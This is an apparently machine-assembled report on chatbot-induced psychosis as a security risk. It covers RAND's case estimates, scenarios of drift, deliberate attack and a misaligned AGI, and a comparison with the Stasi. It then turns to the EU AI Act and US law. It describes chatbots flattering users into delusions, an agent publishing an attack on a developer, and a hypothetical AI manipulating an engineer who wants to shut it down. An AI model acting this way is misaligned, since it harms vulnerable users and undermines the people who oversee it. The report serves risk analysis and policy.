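Medical records are more reliable, and they suggest that vetting would not work well. Of the 28 patients whom Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so a check for past psychosis would have missed them. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that the 28 did not stand out from other patients in hospital stays, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts. An employer could screen out most of them by rejecting everyone who had ever taken psychiatric medication, as 25 of the 28 had, but this would also exclude many healthy people and discourage others from seeing a doctor.

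### How many cases a year?

RAND estimates that there are somewhere between dozens and thousands of cases a year in the United States. The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

cases per year = regular users × share predisposed to psychosis × long sessions per person × chance that a session starts a delusional spiral × chance that the spiral ends in psychosis

Researchers can estimate the first three quantities at least roughly, but nobody has measured either of the two probabilities. The table shows how this gap affects the answer, using round numbers chosen for illustration, not RAND's own.

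| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share predisposed | 1% | 1% |
| Long sessions per person per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a session starts a spiral | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a spiral ends in psychosis | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Cases per year | 50 | 5,000 |

In both columns, a million predisposed people have 100 million long sessions a year. In the low column, these sessions lead to 10,000 spirals, and one in 200 spirals becomes a case, for a total of 50 cases. In the high column, they lead to 100,000 spirals, and one in 20 becomes a case, for a total of 5,000. Each probability differs tenfold between the columns, but the errors multiply, so the totals differ a hundredfold.

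The predisposed share is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on who counts as predisposed. Mehr News reports RAND's figure that about 8% of people worldwide have a psychotic experience at some point in their lives, whereas severe disorders are much rarer. Using 8% instead of 1% would raise the table's results to 400 and 40,000. Those results would probably be too high, since someone who once heard a voice while falling asleep is presumably at less risk than someone with a history of mania, so the last two probabilities should be lower for the broader group.

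The chain also treats each session as independent of the others. In the chat logs, a spiral built up over many sessions, and most of the risk probably came from a small number of very heavy users. Using an average number of sessions hides these people. Mehr News says that RAND offers the calculation as a way to see which assumptions matter rather than as a forecast, and it isn't reliable enough for much more than that.

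The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a different method, asking readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten whether they knew anyone affected. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* puts the yearly rate at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how strict the definition is. Among 100 million users, that would be 1,000 to 10,000 cases a year, which overlaps with the upper part of RAND's range. However, the blog's readers are not typical of the population, and they were diagnosing people they knew.

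Even thousands of AI-induced cases would be hard to detect in national statistics. *First Presentation With Psychotic Symptoms in a Population-Based Sample* used records from five large American health systems between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots. Each year, about 126 in every 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 received a first diagnosis of psychosis, as did 107 in every 100,000 aged 30 to 59. These rates are somewhat too high because they were calculated before the researchers removed mistaken entries. At such rates, a population of 100 million would have more than 100,000 first diagnoses a year without AI. Fifty extra cases would not be noticeable, and 5,000 would add less than 5%, an increase that a change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily hide.

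### Drift, attack and a hostile AI

In RAND's first scenario, chatbots reinforce delusions as a by-product of how companies train them, without anyone intending harm. RAND calls the result "epistemic drift" and expects the most plausible versions to be limited in scale and to affect people with no particular influence over national security.

People who don't hold important positions can still endanger those who do. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a physician's commentary on the RAND report, recalls the 19-year-old who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He was isolated and had a history of relationship difficulties, so the chatbot probably doesn't fully explain his actions.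 But its approval did nothing to stop him, and it gave that approval without a foreign power arranging it.

In the second scenario, an adversary deliberately induces psychosis. The adversary could target a whole population, for example by setting one group against another, or a few chosen people. RAND considers an attack on a whole population far less likely. Kiplinger describes a hypothetical official who comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious and that people must obey it. The official might leak secrets or damage equipment without knowingly working for a foreign government.

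In the third scenario, a severely misaligned AGI does the same for its own purposes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not want. This scenario is closest to the case of the engineer who wants to switch a system off, but it also has the least evidence. No documented case of psychosis involves a chatbot that was trying to cause it, so RAND can only reason about this scenario from the other two.

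### What limits an attack

RAND finds that four kinds of constraint recur across the scenarios: biopsychological, technological and practical, market-based, and strategic.

The biopsychological limit is that most people seem not to be susceptible. Many users receive flattery from chatbots every day and remain sane. Even someone who becomes deluded may not do anything useful to an attacker. According to Kiplinger, RAND notes that it is hard to turn beliefs into actions, and that people more often stop their medication or withdraw from others than become violent. This is a serious obstacle for a spy who wants a particular file, but hardly one for an attacker who only wants the target off work, because withdrawal and illness achieve that.

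RAND expects the leading AI companies to spot a hostile campaign on their services quickly, which would limit such attacks in practice. That is plausible when a campaign involves thousands of accounts, but less so when it involves one official and one chatbot, since OpenAI says that conversations with signs of psychosis are rare and hard to detect. The company also would not see the attack if the target used a model that someone else was running. Kiplinger reports that government employees use unapproved AI tools at work, against their agencies' rules, and may experiment with others at home.

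Market pressure does more to prevent drift than attack. A company whose chatbot is known for making customers ill faces lawsuits and loses business, so it has a reason to fix the product. A government that wants to injure people has no such reason, but it still has to persuade people to use its chatbot instead of better and safer ones.

Psychosis is a clumsy strategic weapon because a psychotic person is unpredictable and soon attracts the attention of colleagues. A recruited spy can follow instructions, and a blackmailed one has a reason to. The country behind the attack could also expect retaliation if it were discovered. A state would therefore probably prefer older methods such as recruitment and blackmail when it wants information or obedience, and consider inducing psychosis only when it wants confusion.

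RAND concludes from these limits that the most worrying plausible harm, whether from an adversary or a misaligned AGI, is to selected individuals or small groups whose judgement matters to national security. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If only a few people are susceptible and only a few of those do any damage, an attack on everybody mostly causes private suffering, but an attack on one person in a sensitive position could seriously affect national security.

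### Would the target keep talking?

The same limits, however, make targeted attacks difficult. An attacker who aims at a whole population can wait to see who turns out to be vulnerable, but if the attacker has to disable one named engineer, that engineer is probably not among the small share of people at high risk.

The engineer would also have to cooperate. In most of the known cases, people chose to talk to a chatbot for weeks or months, often at night and with nobody else reading, and it told them things they were glad to hear. An engineer who thinks an AI system is dangerous doesn't want to confide in it, and if its messages became strange, she could close the window and show them to a colleague.

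This objection is strongest when the engineer knows which system she is talking to. She may distrust one AI but use another for her tax return or her insomnia, and an adversary who controlled that one would not need to overcome her distrust. Some sensitive jobs also create conditions that seem to favour a spiral. Night shifts disturb sleep, and secrecy rules stop people from discussing their worries with family or friends. A chatbot may then seem like the only safe place to discuss them, though typing secrets into it would usually be a crime.

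Nobody has documented a case in which an attacker used a chatbot to steer a chosen person into psychosis. The closest test is an eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which covert argument barely changed political opinions. That result doesn't rule out such an attack, but it suggests that controlling someone's chatbot doesn't necessarily let an attacker control what they think.

### What the Stasi did without computers

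An attacker can harm a target without talking to them. From the 1970s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran covert campaigns against dissidents that worked mostly through the people and institutions around them. It called the method *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition or corrosion.

The evidence is unusually good because the Stasi wrote down its plans and many of the files survived. In Directive 1/76, from January 1976, the Stasi said it aimed to split, paralyse and isolate people it regarded as hostile. The directive recommended ruining reputations with a mixture of true and false information, arranging failures at work to destroy a person's confidence, and making members of a group suspect one another. The East German government wanted international recognition at the time, and these methods attracted less attention abroad than arrests and trials.

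Gerd and Ulrike Poppe, members of the opposition in East Berlin, later found in their files that officers had planned to break up their marriage. Other people lost jobs or friends without knowing why. Estimates put the number of victims in the thousands, and since 2019 German law has offered them a one-off payment. Nobody can say exactly how much illness the campaigns caused, because the victims also lived under a dictatorship that harmed them in other ways. It is hard to tell how much illness chatbots cause for much the same reason.

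A phone call can expose a fake kidnapping by showing that the daughter is safe, but victims of Zersetzung had no such way to rule out that a friend was an informer. In many cases, one was. The victims' suspicions were therefore often correct, like those of the women Florence stalked, but they could not tell which ones, and this uncertainty harmed them. Thousands found out only after Germany opened the files in 1992.

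All this took a great deal of labour. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. Only a fraction of them worked on Zersetzung, but each operation drew on the whole organisation. Officers had to study the target's habits and weaknesses, find or recruit informers close to the target, write a plan, get it approved and keep revising it for months or years.

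AI could make the desk work much cheaper. A language model can read thousands of pages about someone in minutes and write in the style of an angry neighbour or a disappointed employer. Rathbun needed no staff to search Shambaugh's past contributions and turn them into an accusation. Cost forced even the Stasi to choose its targets, so if it fell sharply, private individuals could become targets of attacks that once required a state.

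But the Stasi's power probably came more from what it could do beyond desk work. It could have a person passed over for promotion or refused a university place, and it could place an informer among their trusted friends. A model that only writes convincing letters can do none of this. It would have more of this power inside an organisation that gave it access to e-mail, calendars and personnel records, where it could affect how colleagues see each other. For an engineer who works alongside AI agents, what the agents are allowed to read and send is therefore a more practical concern than how persuasive they are.

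The Stasi's record also shows the limits of the method. It badly harmed many people, but even with the Stasi's advantages it did not stop the opposition from growing, and the East German government fell in 1989.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's objection

The limits RAND identifies apply to people and chatbots as they are now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the cases of psychosis hint at something worse. They discuss the cases in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

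Yudkowsky and Soares's main point is about control. A chatbot will correctly explain that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is harmful, then flatter such a person in a long conversation. This went on for months while the chatbot's makers, under pressure from the press, tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chatbot to a man called John who agrees that it is wrong to tell vulnerable friends they are geniuses, but keeps telling them so. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if all the friends he harmed were already fragile.

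The common objection that many users would have become ill anyway does not excuse the chatbot's behaviour, just as it would not excuse John's. Many would have, since about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some time and there are hundreds of millions of users.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their second point, about manipulation, only in passing. Some of the people affected had no history of mental illness or obvious risk factors, which they call "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people as it improves. The argument has some force, because these systems harmed people by accident, as a side effect of being agreeable, and a more capable system that was trying to do harm would probably do more.

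The comparison with John doesn't help here because it sets aside whether his friends were healthy, which is the question that matters. Torous's warning about missing medical details applies to the press reports that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. The Vanderbilt records are better evidence, and they contained only three previously healthy people whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have triggered.

It is also doubtful that a system would cause more of this harm by trying to than chatbots have caused by accident. The chatbots harmed people by pleasing them, and hostility would put people off. The best reply in support of Yudkowsky and Soares is that a hostile system could still be pleasant. A system that used flattery to cause harm would be more dangerous than one that flattered without that aim, but it would still need to find someone who wanted the flattery.

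Later evidence fits both views. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, so developers can suppress this behaviour, and more capable models are not necessarily more harmful. But Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted in August 2025 that companies would reduce the problem, and they expect it to return in other forms because they think training has only hidden the cause. They also concede that current models don't seem to seek out psychosis strategically. "A small amount" is a fair description of the evidence, and overturning RAND's view that most people are not susceptible would take much more.

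### People who test AI for a living

Red-teamers, testers who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix it, already have to keep talking to hostile systems. They often have to play a stalker, an abuser or someone in despair, sometimes for hours, and read the model's replies.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mental health of these red-teamers is a neglected matter of workplace safety. Unlike content moderators, who review cruelty that others have produced, red-teamers help to produce it and have to think like the person who would want it. The paper therefore looks for lessons in professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. It argues by comparison and does not establish how many red-teamers become ill.

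The evidence that moderation can harm moderators is firmer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't prove that any particular moderator was harmed, and the worst of what they saw was real violence in pictures and video, which most chatbot testers don't have to watch. But when a tester tries to provoke abuse, the model may direct it at her, using whatever she has said about herself.

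Rotation is the simplest protection. If testers spend a few days on suicide or sexual violence and then move to something dull, nobody spends months on the worst material. The employer loses some expertise, because the person who has spent longest on a subject usually finds the most faults. Working in pairs costs more, but it also addresses the main danger in a delusional spiral, which is that nobody outside the conversation is reading it. A partner who hasn't spent the afternoon with the model can notice when a colleague begins to take it seriously.

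A second chatbot can sometimes help a person out of a delusion. Allan Brooks escaped his mathematical delusion partly by asking a different chatbot, which saw his claims without the long history and judged them baseless. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when journalists tested this second chatbot, it too could end up endorsing such claims. The fresh start probably helped Brooks more than the choice of model did. A human partner can also see whether the person has slept.

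Psychological support works only if people use it. Actors have routines for leaving a role after a performance, and therapists discuss hard cases with a supervisor, so both treat strain as an ordinary part of the work. Testers need similar support, ideally from someone who does not report to their manager. Contractors do much of this work, but they may have no such support and can lose their income by asking for a break.

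### Protecting people in sensitive posts

RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use, that developers measure and publish how often their models reinforce delusions, and that the government include attacks using AI-induced psychosis in its security exercises. It also recommends training in digital literacy and "cognitive resilience" for people in important or high-risk positions who have no known history of psychosis.

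Of these, training has the weakest support. Ms. A knew a good deal about how language models work, but that knowledge did not protect her. Training might do more good if it taught people to notice changes in each other, since a person who is losing touch with reality has difficulty noticing it alone. Team members don't need to be AI experts to learn that a colleague who has stopped sleeping and talks constantly about one chatbot needs help.

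An affected employee will hide the problem if admitting it would end their career. The American military has faced this with people who work with nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program continually checks their fitness and can temporarily remove them from those duties. People have a reason to speak up early if removal is temporary and carries no disgrace. AI developers could take the same approach with the few employees who can approve or halt a powerful system.

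They could also give attackers less reason to target those employees. The rule that no one may handle a nuclear weapon alone exists partly because any individual might become ill or disloyal. If three people can each switch off an AI system on their own, driving one of them to a breakdown would not prevent a shutdown. If all three had to agree, an attacker could keep the system running by incapacitating just one. It therefore makes sense to require agreement to start something dangerous but to let any one person stop it.

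## The European ban on manipulative AI and the laws around it

Unlike the rules companies adopt voluntarily, the European Union's AI Act is binding. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, even if nobody intended the harm. This is probably the closest any law comes to a general ban on psychological attacks by AI. But the article is about manipulation that leads people into bad decisions, so it fits fraud better than an attack that only leaves someone terrified.

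### What Article 5 prohibits

Two of the article's bans matter here. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, lists four conditions for point (a), the manipulation ban. A case must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
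4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b), the vulnerability ban, has the same structure. As worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires no particular technique, but the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The main guide to these terms is the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

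**Techniques.** Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, for example with background sounds that make them anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two. Without that change, the ban would not have covered flattering chatbots and cloned voices, because people consciously perceive both.

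The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects children under 18, older people, people with long-term physical or mental impairments, and groups such as migrants and the very poor. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break the manipulation ban.

A technique materially distorts behaviour if it substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. Open persuasion with accurate information remains legal. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation was personalised. This exception matters for delusions because the average user can be flattered every day without becoming ill.

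The Commission borrowed part of this test from an EU directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published in November 2026, would replace that directive, so the guidelines may need revising.

Significant harm under the ban can be physical, psychological or financial. The ban covers harm that has already happened and harm that is reasonably likely. Lasting or irreversible harm usually counts as significant, while brief and reversible harm may not.

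As written, the manipulation ban covers techniques that impair someone's judgement and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, with harm following from that decision. A panic attack does not fit this pattern, because the message causes the fear directly. The guidelines are looser, since their examples of harm include distress and insomnia from AI-driven harassment, with no mention of a decision by the victim. A court might prefer the text, especially as the Commission itself wants bans with such high fines to be read narrowly.

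The ban can apply even if nobody intended to harm or manipulate anyone. The European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings that reward them. But it exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the developer took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. An authority would therefore ask what harm a company should have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. This is a sensible approach to sycophancy, which developers can produce without meaning to.

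### Four situations

Most of the cases described so far happened in the United States, but similar events could happen in the EU. The table gives the likely result for each kind of event.

| Situation | Banned technique? | Distorted behaviour? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress call with a cloned voice | Yes, deception | Yes, if the victim pays | Depends on the loss | Probably banned |
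| Chatbot that reinforces delusions | Arguable | Yes, if the user stops medication, for example | Yes, if the user becomes seriously ill | Depends on the developer's safeguards |
| Agent that publishes an attack | Yes, if it misleads readers | Only if readers act on it | Hard to show | Usually not banned |
| State that targets an official | Probably | Yes, if the official acts on it | Probably | Excluded if the system serves only national security |

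The distress call is the easiest case, because the guidelines give a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice as an example of deception. The caller cannot rely on the exemption for purely personal activities, which does not cover crimes. The main doubt is how much money a victim must lose for the ban to apply. In its May review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission said it would watch how member states interpret significant financial harm. Deborah Del Mastro's loss of $5,400 might count as significant for a person of modest means. The case would be weaker if the caller had only wanted to frighten her, because she would have made no payment and her terror lasted only five hours.

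Whether the ban covers the chatbot case depends on what the developer did and could foresee. Someone who stops medication because a chatbot has confirmed a delusion has made a harmful decision, and the guidelines list a chatbot that promotes self-harm as an example of physical harm. The developer could respond that the flattery was incidental and that it had tested the model for flattery. It could also argue that outside events, such as lost sleep or a bereavement, caused the illness, since the guidelines exclude harm from causes a developer could not reasonably foresee or control. That defence would be weaker for a company that had released a model despite its own testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

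The vulnerability ban may also apply if the user is a child or has a long-term mental illness. It would apply more clearly to a 16-year-old than to an adult in a first psychotic episode, who may have had no long-term impairment for the chatbot to exploit. The European Commission thinks the most harmful companion and self-help chatbots may already fall under the bans, and it is monitoring the rest.

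The bans leave a gap for attacks that consist of publishing material about a person. The Commission's review concluded that neither ban covered systems that make fake sexual images of real people, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The same reasoning applies to MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh, because it did not change his decision.

However, the manipulation ban also covers harm to "another person". If an employer had believed the post and refused to hire Shambaugh, the post would have distorted the employer's decision and harmed Shambaugh. There is no evidence that this happened. James Florence's chatbots fit this part of the ban much better, since any stranger who contacted the woman they impersonated did so because of a deception, and she was harmed.

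Rathbun's operator might escape the Act anyway by claiming that the social experiment was a purely personal activity. This would not protect someone who had committed a crime, but not every cruel or false post is criminal. Suppliers of agent software remain responsible for foreseeable misuse, even if they give it away under an open-source licence.

The EU has since closed the gap for fake sexual images with a separate ban. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on December 2. The ban would not help Shambaugh, whose attacker used only words.

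The Act may not apply to an attack by a hostile state, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. It is unclear whether "national security" covers a foreign intelligence service driving a European official into psychosis, since the court rulings quoted in the guidelines are about a state protecting itself. In practice this hardly matters, because a foreign government would not pay the fine. But if it had used an ordinary commercial chatbot, the company that provides the chatbot would still have to meet its own obligations.

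The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. If a model in laboratory testing manipulated an engineer who wanted to switch it off, Article 5 would probably not cover the incident. The article could apply if her company had already put the model into service for its own work in the EU.

### Who enforces the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), smaller businesses face a lower maximum, and national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. During an attack, such an order could be more useful than a fine, but companies generally have up to 15 working days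 to comply.

The bans applied for 18 months before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has supervised systems made by the company that built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, including a companion app that runs on another company's model. Anyone who suspects a violation can file a complaint.

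No fine or decision under either manipulation ban seems to have been made public by early December 2026, though authorities may have opened cases without announcing them. The ban's effect on chatbots is therefore still unknown. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that these concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, their training data and copyright. The Commission is also planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins at other organisations, rather than over manipulation, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

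### The code of practice for developers

The AI Act also regulates the models behind chatbots and agents. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they are doing this.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It covers attempts aimed at large populations or at "high-stakes decision-makers". An official or a senior engineer could be such a decision-maker, which makes the code more relevant to psychological attacks than the company thresholds discussed earlier, which focus on mass harm. But the risk must be systemic, so the code applies to the damage that follows from disabling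 that person rather than to the injury itself.

A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework that defines levels of risk. Before releasing a model, the developer must test it, work out how it could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, and it reports its conclusions to the AI Office. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, generally within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

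The code does not set a level at which manipulation becomes unacceptable, so developers define their own. The measurements are also weak, because counting a model's manipulative phrases does not reliably predict how many people it will sway. The incident reports may prove more valuable, because they could give regulators records of real injuries that outsiders now see mainly through lawsuits.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

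### Criminal law: Carter and the British offence

Criminal courts have punished people for harming someone with words alone. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. She was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide after she had sent him messages for days urging him to kill himself. Roy began the attempt, became frightened and stopped. According to the judge, Carter then told him by telephone to continue, and she neither called for help nor told him to stop. The judge sentenced her to two and a half years, with 15 months to be served.

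The judge based the conviction on that call, not on the earlier messages. By stopping, Roy had shown that he could still resist the messages, so the judge did not treat them as the cause of his death. Nobody recorded the call, and the main evidence of what Carter said was a message she later sent to a friend. A chatbot conversation would leave a much better record, because the log would contain the exact words if a user wrote that they had changed their mind and the chatbot urged them on.

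The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to encourage or assist serious self-harm, even if no one is hurt. The offender must do something capable of encouraging serious self-harm and intend it to have that effect. The maximum sentence is five years. The first person prosecuted for the offence, Tyler Webb, had urged a vulnerable woman he met online to injure and kill herself. A court in Leicester sentenced him in July 2025.

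Manslaughter in Massachusetts requires a death, but reckless conduct is enough, so it could apply to someone who ignored an obvious danger. The British offence could apply even if the victim comes to no harm, but not to someone who was merely careless.

### Who would be the defendant?

A language model cannot be a defendant in either place because it is not a legal person. If someone instructs a chatbot to drive a victim to self-harm, the case is simple because the chatbot is only their tool. Courts could treat that person much as they treated Carter and Florence.

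An operator who leaves an agent unattended is harder to convict. If Rathbun had encouraged Shambaugh to hurt himself without its operator's knowledge, the operator would not have committed the British offence, which requires intent. A Massachusetts prosecutor could argue that letting the agent contact people unsupervised was reckless, but would have to show that the operator ignored a serious danger to life. After several public incidents, this would be easier to prove than in February 2026.

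Convicting a company raises a different problem, because many employees may each know only a little. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a case over a nursing home resident's death, Massachusetts's highest court refused to combine several employees' knowledge to convict their employer of manslaughter, and required that at least one employee be individually guilty. At an AI company, one team may choose the training ratings, another read reports of distressed users and a third approve the release, without any one person being reckless enough to convict.

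Article 5 and civil suits over deaths both avoid part of this problem because they do not require a guilty person, but neither can lead to a prison sentence for a reckless executive. In the civil suits, the families must also prove what caused the harm.

### American laws on companion chatbots

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5, but some states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since people use it for companionship as well as work.

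Under SB 243, a company must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring at-risk users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

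New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to help, and remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Utah and Illinois have narrower laws on AI in mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts how their makers use patients' data. Illinois forbids using AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks such as administration.

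These laws deal much better with suicide than with delusions. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law requires a chatbot to question a delusion or forbids it from flattering the user. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI does not contradict a user's belief that it is conscious or has confirmed a great discovery.

Both laws rely on crisis referrals, which OpenAI says Adam Raine received many times. Neither requires companies to alert a parent or another person in an emergency. California lawmakers passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots.

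The laws also protect only users. A break reminder or a hotline number does not help a woman whose stalker has set up a chatbot to impersonate her.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits American lawmakers' power to restrict what chatbots produce. A government that could ban upsetting or manipulative words from software might use the same power against unpopular opinions. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, the company that made it may have one, and users have a right to hear what it produces.

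Courts have rejected this objection when someone pressed a vulnerable person towards death. Massachusetts's highest court upheld Carter's conviction in 2019, reasoning that the state may punish reckless pressure that overcomes a vulnerable person's will to live. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. But in 2014, in a case about a man who had posed as a suicidal nurse online, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, and allowed the state to punish only assistance. The Minnesota law covered general encouragement, while Carter had put sustained pressure on one person whose weaknesses she knew, and a chatbot could do either.

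In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would find the messages threatening. If an AI agent writes a threat that its operator never reads, prosecutors may be unable to prove this about anyone.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that it did, but she let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeal court could decide the question.

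Rules that require a company to disclose a fact, such as that its chatbot is an AI, are the easiest to defend, because American courts generally give the government more room to require factual disclosures in commerce. Limits on what chatbots may tell minors are harder to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, though a video game, unlike a chatbot, does not reply to a child's private messages.

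European law also protects free expression but gives governments more room to restrict it, provided the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The European Commission argues that the bans in Article 5 help protect freedom of expression and thought. This argument is fair when a system deceives people or exploits an illness, but less clear when a chatbot tells a healthy adult that she is a prophet, since a human preacher may legally tell her the same thing.
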